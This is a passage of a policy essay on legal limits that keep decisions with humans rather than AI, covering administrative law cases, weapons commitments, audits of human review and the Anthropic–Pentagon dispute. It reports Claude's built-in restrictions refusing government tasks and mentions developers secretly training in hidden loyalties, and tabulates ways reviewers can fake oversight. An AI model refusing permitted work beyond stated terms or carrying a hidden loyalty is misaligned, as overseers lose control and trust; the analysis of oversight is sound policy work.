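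Of these measures, this bill comes closest to the boundary in everyday administration, but it is too broad in one respect. It covers state-owned entities as well as agencies, so a state-owned ski resort might need an employee to decide every refund, even though using AI for that is an economic use by function. The bill also contains exceptions, which could matter more than the prohibition if they cover routine benefits. It has been in an Assembly committee since January 2026.

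### A refused residence permit

A residence permit shows how far the German and French tests differ. Suppose a cook applies to renew hers, and both countries have authorised automated decisions on permits. The office can use either a fixed program that applies criteria officials wrote or a model that revises its own criteria as new cases arrive.

In the simplest version, the statute requires an income of €1,500 a month and allows no exceptions. The cook earns €1,450, and the fixed program refuses her. Both countries would allow this, though in France the letter would have to mention the algorithm, and a person would have to look at her case if she complained.

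Now suppose the statute requires "secure" income, and the cook earns all her money in a seven-month tourist season. The self-revising model has learned that seasonal workers often lose their jobs, so it refuses her. Applying a word like "secure" takes judgment, but German courts generally treat such a term as having one right answer, which they can check in full, so the official has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 35a would therefore let the model decide, while the French rule would not, because the criterion came from the model.

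The results reverse if the statute lets the office waive the income requirement in cases of hardship. Suppose the ministry has published a points table, with two points for each child at school and one for each year of residence, and the office grants a waiver at six. The cook has one child at school and has lived there for three years, so the fixed program gives her five points and refuses the waiver. German law would forbid this automated refusal because the waiver is discretionary. French law would allow it because officials fixed the criteria in advance. But if the table gave points for illness, it would use health data, and French law would forbid it too.

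| | Fixed program | Model that revises its own criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Official has no discretion | Both countries allow it | Germany allows it, France forbids it |
| Official may waive the requirement | Germany forbids it, France allows it | Both countries forbid it |

The boundary would give the same results as the French rule here. The fixed program carries out choices that people made, so it holds no decision authority even when it applies the hardship table. The self-revising model holds that authority in both rows because it produces its own reasons. But the German rule also protects discretion, which the boundary doesn't. If the cook's mother is dying in the next street, only someone with discretion can take that into account, because the points table has no line for it. A human clerk bound by the table couldn't consider it either.

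### When nobody made up their mind

An Australian case shows that requiring human thought can hurt the person it seems to protect. In 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template and sent him the resulting letter without reading it. The letter offered to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest, which had reached about A$345,000 by May 2015.

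In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed that the letter would naturally be read to mean that the payment would clear the debt. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision and Pintarich lost. The judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such situations were unlikely to arise often.

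Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the usual idea of a decision, as a human conclusion that someone then announces, might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He argued that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that looks like a decision because its official was thinking of something else. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

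The majority's test doesn't stop an agency from sending machine-written letters, although supporters of the boundary might welcome the idea that a machine can't make a decision. The test only lets the agency withdraw from the letters afterwards, which becomes easier the less its officials think. The same reasoning could also hurt someone refused by a machine, because Australian law lets people challenge "decisions", and the agency might reply that it never made one. The ruling didn't settle that question. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether traditional doctrine still suits automated government, and *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible meaning of "decision".

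Some Australian statutes, such as the law on registering business names that Kerr cites, avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own. That protects citizens who rely on the decision, but it also lets computers make decisions that involve judgment, which the boundary would forbid. A better rule for supporters of the boundary would bind the agency to whatever it sends out and also punish it for letting a machine decide.

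### Holding office and taking part in politics

Most rules on who may hold office exclude AI by accident. The US Constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 and to have been citizens for seven years. Software can't meet the second condition unless the law makes it a citizen, so a change in citizenship law could remove the exclusion. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, apparently for publicity.

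The Constitution sets no age, citizenship or training requirement for federal judges. The framers surely assumed judges would be people, and a court would probably say so, but the text doesn't explicitly bar AI from the judiciary, the branch where using it may soon be most tempting. Eligibility rules also apply only to whoever formally holds the post. They would not have stopped Victor Miller from letting a chatbot run Cheyenne if he had been elected mayor, and they didn't stop Albania from calling Diella, an AI system, a minister.

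California's legislature has considered whether an AI can count as a member of the public. A bill there would specify that words such as "person" and "participant" in the state's open-government laws cover human beings and legally recognised entities, but not AI systems or robots (BillTrack50, 2026). These include the laws on public records, open meetings and environmental review. The aim is to prevent automated systems from overwhelming agencies with requests and comments. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and it crossed to the second chamber on 4 May 2026 and went to committee there two weeks later.

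By barring AI from speaking at meetings, the bill would protect the process through which people influence officials. It wouldn't change how officials make decisions, so it isn't a ban on AI holding governance roles. The protection is partial because the bill would settle who is speaking but not limit how much they can say. A company is a legally recognised entity, so it could still have an AI write 10,000 objections to a housing project in the company's own name. Unlike Ohio's House Bill 469, the bill wouldn't restrict AI's role in companies.

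A broader clause in Italy's Law 132 bars uses of AI that prejudice the democratic conduct of institutional and political life. An AI that quietly ran a ministry might well violate it, but so might a flood of fake videos. Because the clause has no definition or penalty, it is more useful for interpreting other rules than for preventing violations.

### Nuclear weapons and lethal force

The use of nuclear weapons is the decision that governments have most clearly promised to leave to people. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress adopted a similar statement of policy the next month. None of these commitments included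 a penalty for violations or a way for one country to check what the other had built.

The 2022 review covers the information a president acts on, while the agreement with Xi covers only the decision. A president who had ten minutes to respond and only an AI's warning of incoming missiles to rely on could still satisfy the agreement. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Human control helped that night because Petrov had a reason to doubt the system and was willing to act on that doubt.

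Governments have promised less about other weapons. A Pentagon directive reissued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgment by sending an autonomous weapon into an area, where it may then choose its own targets. In 2018, China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that are impossible to stop once started.

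Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a stricter bill in March 2026, after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's request for limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Hill's *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026) reports that it would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance at home. Slotkin's office argued that armed forces must reserve some decisions for people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", which is the reasoning behind a hard boundary, applied here to military force.

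The provision's effect would depend on what counts as authorisation. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes the same provision as a ban on lethal force without human "input", a weaker requirement. An officer who approves each target has authorised each killing, but one who approves an AI's list of 500 targets may have given little more than input. BGR also reports the Pentagon's reply that its guidelines already forbid AI to decide on its own to kill. Even if they do, the bill would make it harder for a later secretary of defense to change the rule.

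Elsewhere, lawmakers have often exempted the armed forces, which anyone who fears a coup would want the law to cover. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Italy's Law 132 exempts the intelligence services, the armed forces' work on national defence and some police work on national security, though these bodies must still respect constitutional rights and the clause on democratic life.

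### Prohibitions and weaker requirements

| Rule | What it reserves for people | Status | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, court opinion | Every judicial ruling | Issued December 2022 | No specific penalty |
| Italy, Law 132, Article 15 | Interpreting law, assessing evidence, ruling | In force since October 2025 | No penalty stated, so ordinary appeal |
| Colombia, T-323 | The judge's own reasoning and ruling | Decided August 2024 | A court can find a breach of due process |
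| EU, AI Act | Oversight of AI that assists judges | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Fines for companies; each country decides about public bodies |
| Germany, section 35a | Decisions with discretion or a margin of assessment | In force since January 2017 | A court can annul the decision |
| France, 2018 ruling | Control of the algorithm's rules, and review on complaint | In force | A court can annul the decision |
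| Australia, *Pintarich* | Reaching a conclusion | Decided May 2018 | The letter may have no legal effect |
| Sweden, Administrative Procedure Act | Nothing in general | In force since July 2018 | None for automation itself |
| New York, A 7278 | Decisions on rights, benefits and services | In committee | The bill provides for enforcement |
| California bill | Taking part under open-government laws | In second chamber, May 2026 | An AI has no standing of its own |
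| US and China, 2024 statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment | None |
| Slotkin's bill | Lethal force and nuclear launch | Introduced March 2026 | The use would be unlawful |

China's opinion and Italy's Article 15 are true prohibitions, because they reserve the decision for people even if a machine would decide better. Colombia's ruling likewise reserves judges' reasoning for people, although it leaves judges considerable room to use AI. The New York bill and Slotkin's bill would add prohibitions for administration and the armed forces. The promise about nuclear weapons also amounts to a prohibition, though it isn't law.

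The EU's AI Act and the French ruling only require a person somewhere in the process. In France, that person may not be involved until someone complains, and many people who are wrongly refused never complain. Section 35a prohibits discretionary decisions made without an official's involvement, but a signature is enough to satisfy it. Courts can still annul a decision if the official did not exercise discretion. Under *Pintarich*, a decision does not exist unless a person makes it, but the ruling does not forbid an agency to act as though one exists.

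The strictest rules don't give people the strongest remedies. If a program refuses a cook's hardship request in Germany, the cook can ask a court to annul the refusal, and the agency's records will usually show whether an official handled the request. An Italian defendant has a much broader right, since the law reserves every step of the judgment to a magistrate. But if the magistrate signed a model's assessment of the witnesses without thinking about it, the judgment would look the same as any other.

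## How a prohibition could be enforced

A defendant's right to be judged by a human is hard to use if the defendant can't find out whether a magistrate or a model assessed the evidence. Any law against AI decisions will have some version of this problem, so legislators have to decide who can act on a breach and what they must prove.

### Offices, decisions and names

A constitution could reserve public office for natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or software. Election officials or a rival candidate could then challenge an AI before it took office, and a government couldn't repeal the rule by an ordinary vote. But the rule would only cover an AI that is openly appointed, so it would not have stopped Victor Miller from handing his decisions to a chatbot. The rule also needs to specify who may bring a case. The Albanian members of parliament who challenged Diella's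 title lost because the Constitutional Court found it had no jurisdiction. A clause giving standing to an ombudsman, or to a tenth of parliament, might have avoided that.

A law could also deny legal effect to anything an AI decides. An agency whose fines and refusals keep failing in court has a strong reason to put people back in charge. But voiding every AI decision would hurt people who did nothing wrong. If an AI had been deciding building permits for two years, thousands of families might find that their houses were illegal. Legislators can avoid this by letting only the person harmed by a decision cancel it. Even then, someone who overturns a refusal gets only a new decision, perhaps months later, and judges will be reluctant to cancel 100,000 tax assessments at once.

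The law could also require a named official to give reasons for each decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that Canada's directive on automated decisions, which binds federal institutions, requires a human to make the final decision when a system is at either of the two highest impact levels. The paper proposes using a digital credential to tie each AI agent to the responsible official, and requiring the agent to refer the case to a person for the final decision. A claimant would know whom to question, and a court could demand that official's own reasons. But the named official may be a junior clerk who signs hundreds of letters a day and takes the blame for all of them.

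Naming an official therefore works only alongside a caseload limit. A staff union or an auditor can check this by comparing the number of decisions with the hours worked, without opening any files. Agencies will constantly resist the limit. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI delivers its promised productivity only to the extent that people relax their oversight. A general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself, whereas a narrow tool leaves the officer to add context and judgment. An agency could also obey the limit by letting cases queue, so parliament would have to fund enough reviewers.

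### Contracts, registers, audits and lawsuits

A purchasing office can write the boundary into its contracts, for example by requiring software that cannot issue a decision by itself, and can withhold payment from a supplier that doesn't comply. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether human oversight in Europe is real. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and in February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI.

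Contracts are a weak way to enforce the ban because the buyer is the body the ban is supposed to restrain. Using records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit, Biddle showed in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the Pentagon had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

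Contracts could also require an *execution gate*, software that blocks an AI's action until it has the right authorisation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes one with an independently governed monitor and a log that is hard to alter, but Ahn has not built it. A gate would stop an AI from sending out refusals overnight without an official's approval. It could confirm that an official clicked "approve", but not that she had thought about the case.

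A public register lists the systems each agency uses and what they do, so journalists and opposition politicians can spot any that have started making decisions, but it fails if agencies leave it empty. The British government announced in February 2024 that departments would have to register their algorithmic tools, and The Guardian reported that November that none had registered any since. A stronger law would stop agencies from enforcing any decision that an unregistered system helped to make.

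Auditors can examine logs that outsiders never see. They need a legal right to the records and a budget that the audited ministry can't cut. They also have to test what officials do, because almost every agency will have a written policy on human oversight, whether or not its officials follow it.

A right to sue doesn't depend on the government's goodwill, which matters if ministers want to break the rule. But the claimant has to learn that an AI decided her case and then pay a lawyer, and few people would do that over €80 a month. Legislators could let charities sue on behalf of groups. They could also require the agency, which holds the records, to prove that a person made the decision.

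### Staff who can work without AI

A court is unlikely to order an agency to stop using an AI if pensions would stop too. Removal can be hard even when the agency itself orders it, and an agency that wanted to keep its AI would have even less reason to hurry. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites several accounts that American forces kept using Claude for intelligence and targeting during strikes on Iran because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

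Legislators could list the functions that must continue if AI is shut down, such as paying pensions and holding bail hearings, and set a minimum number of trained people for each. If agencies also had to work without AI for a week each year, an auditor should choose the dates, because the agencies would otherwise pick a quiet week and bring back retired staff.

### Proving who decided

An official can paste a claimant's file into a chatbot on her own phone, adopt its answer and write it up in her own words. The office's logs would show a person working alone. Many officials don't need their own phones for this. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 59% of American state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available by 2024.

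An official who uses a chatbot this way breaches the boundary only if they have stopped judging its answers. Investigators can look for several kinds of evidence of this, but officials or agencies can manipulate all of them.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Whether the official opened the file before seeing the recommendation | Click through the file unread, or use a private device |
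| Review times | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Leave the file open while doing something else |
| Disagreement rates | Officials who never reject a recommendation | Reject some at random, or change trivial details |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Warn reviewers, or learn to recognise the planted cases |
| Interviews about past cases | Whether the official understands her own decision | Rehearse the answers |

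Review times are most useful when they are too short for an official to have assessed the AI system's recommendation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved an AI system's military targets in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. Nobody can assess a target in that time. Longer review times are harder to interpret, because the official may have spent most of the time on something else.

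Ahn counts rejection rates, written reasons and review times as evidence of real supervision, but warns that a high rate of corrections proves little. Suppose 5% of an AI's recommendations are wrong and a lazy reviewer rejects 5% at random. A perfect reviewer would also reject 5%. But if auditors plant 40 wrong recommendations, the lazy reviewer will catch about two, while one who reads the files and spots 60% of mistakes will catch 24. The auditors would have to use invented claimants, or step in before a planted mistake harmed anyone.

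An auditor couldn't detect private use of a chatbot from any of these figures, but might detect it in an interview. The auditor could pick ten recent decisions, give the official the files, and ask what she would have done in each case if one fact had been different. Someone who had thought about the case could usually answer. But interviews take time, and honest officials forget cases too. Investigators will therefore find it much easier to show that an office routinely follows its AI than to prove that an AI made one particular decision.

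### Limits that developers set

Developers can restrict their models before any agency buys them. A *model specification*, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describes how the developer wants the model to behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. Developers can also add separate safeguards that detect or block misuse, and they can require customers to agree to usage terms.

Training does not make a model follow its specification every time. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with prompts written to probe their developers' published rules. When each developer's own model judged the answers, Anthropic's model followed its developer's rules about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These are old models, and some of the failures were judging errors, such as marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule called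 for only generic advice. Still, a hard boundary would need far better compliance than 82%.

Suppose a developer trains a model to advise on benefit claims but never to decide them. Even a perfectly obedient model would have trouble following this rule, because it would write the same thing, such as "refuse, because the application was late", whether it was advising or deciding. Which one it is doing depends on what the official does next, and the model usually can't see that.

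### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute tested whether a developer can keep restrictions that a government rejects. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from contracts and subcontracts.

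Two courts reviewed designations under different statutes and reached opposite results. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation 2–1. It relied on a 2018 procurement law covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

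The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list that includes "sabotage", covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

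In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

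The dispute suggests that a supplier can refuse to take part but can't enforce a prohibition alone. The California court found that Anthropic's usage terms were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its model. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If five suppliers each have an 80% chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 33%. The September ruling gives suppliers another reason to accept. Anthropic's refusal did draw public attention to the issue, and Senator Slotkin introduced her bill on autonomous weapons within weeks.

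It is harder to say whether suppliers *should* have this power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a post quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know before an operation whether their software will work. Supporters of the boundary also have reason to be wary, because a company that can train a limit into a model can also remove it, or train in a secret loyalty.

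But Anthropic stated its two limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and declining to sell something is not governing. A sensible rule would let suppliers refuse openly without punishment, and forbid them to change a model's behaviour secretly after the sale. After the September ruling, suppliers can't safely rely on being able to refuse without punishment. The ruling's reasoning about unpredictability also applies well beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

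Legislators could write the limits themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes "public constitutional AI", in which public bodies adopt a model's rules, publish their reasons and amend the rules through public procedures. Voters could then remove the people who set the limits. But a ministry that could amend the rules alone could delete any that restrained it, so the legislature should keep the power to change them.

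### A model statute

This short statute is only an illustration of how the tools could fit together.

A prohibition could bar AI systems from holding public office. It could also bar them from making decisions that bind a person by force of law, unless published rules fix the outcome and applying them takes no judgment. An official would have to make every other such decision, sign it and give reasons, and would need the power, knowledge and time to decide otherwise. An independent auditor would set a minimum review time for each class of case, and no agency could assign an official more cases than that time allows. A person harmed by a decision could ask a court to cancel it, and the agency would have to prove that it had complied with these rules. Decisions in a person's favour would stand, except in cases of fraud. Each agency would also have to register its AI systems, keep logs for the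 auditor, allow the auditor to plant errors, and run essential services without AI for one week a year, on dates the auditor chooses.

If two reviewers at a benefits office must approve 400 AI recommendations a day, and each has six hours for cases after meetings and breaks, they have an average of 1.8 minutes per case. Even if they worked eight hours without a break, they would have only 2.4 minutes.

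If the auditor sets a minimum of 20 minutes per claim, each reviewer can take 18 claims a day, and the two of them can lawfully decide 36. Reviewing all 400 would take 23 people. But under clause 1, software may decide claims that depend only on fixed criteria, such as age and length of residence. If 250 of the 400 are of this kind, the other 150 need nine reviewers. Hiring seven more at €60,000 each would cost €420,000 a year. With 220 working days a year, that is about €13 for each claim that needs judgment.

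Suppose the office refuses a man's application because it came late without good cause, and he sues before the office has hired anyone. The agency has to prove that the reviewer who signed the refusal had time to consider it. The logs show two people approving 400 recommendations that day, so the court cancels the refusal and the agency has to decide again. Clause 3 puts the duty on the agency, so the reviewer doesn't take the blame for an impossible caseload.

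The caseload limit would also help during the annual week without AI. If a claim takes an hour to decide without AI, nine reviewers could decide 54 a day, enough for the most urgent claims, while two could decide only 12.

An office could escape most of this by replacing "good cause" with a points table, like the one in the residence permit example. Parliament should therefore require its own approval before an agency gives up discretion in this way.

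### Enforcement between states

Most of the prohibition doesn't need a treaty. If France let AI decide tax appeals, Germany would lose little by keeping human judges. The pressure to abandon it is greatest in war, where a country that waits for human approval may fear that its enemy doesn't.

Suppose a rule requires two rival states to keep people in control of their weapons. Each state gets 4 if both comply and 2 if neither does. A state that complies alone gets 0, and one that breaks the rule alone gets 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 4*p* and breaking the rule is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Complying is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Both states would prefer that both complied, but they may both break the rule because neither trusts the other enough. If breaking the rule alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a state would do better by breaking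 it even if it were certain that its rival would comply, so an agreement would also need penalties.

Inspections can raise *p* when breaches are visible. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces, whose missiles and bombers are large enough to count. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

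Human control of AI weapons is more like the second case. A drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other the day after an inspection. States could invite observers to exercises, or keep sealed logs for investigators to open after an incident, but both would reveal military secrets. Physical controls are easier to check. Inspectors could confirm that a missile can't launch until two people turn separate keys, but not whether those people would be relying on an AI's warning.
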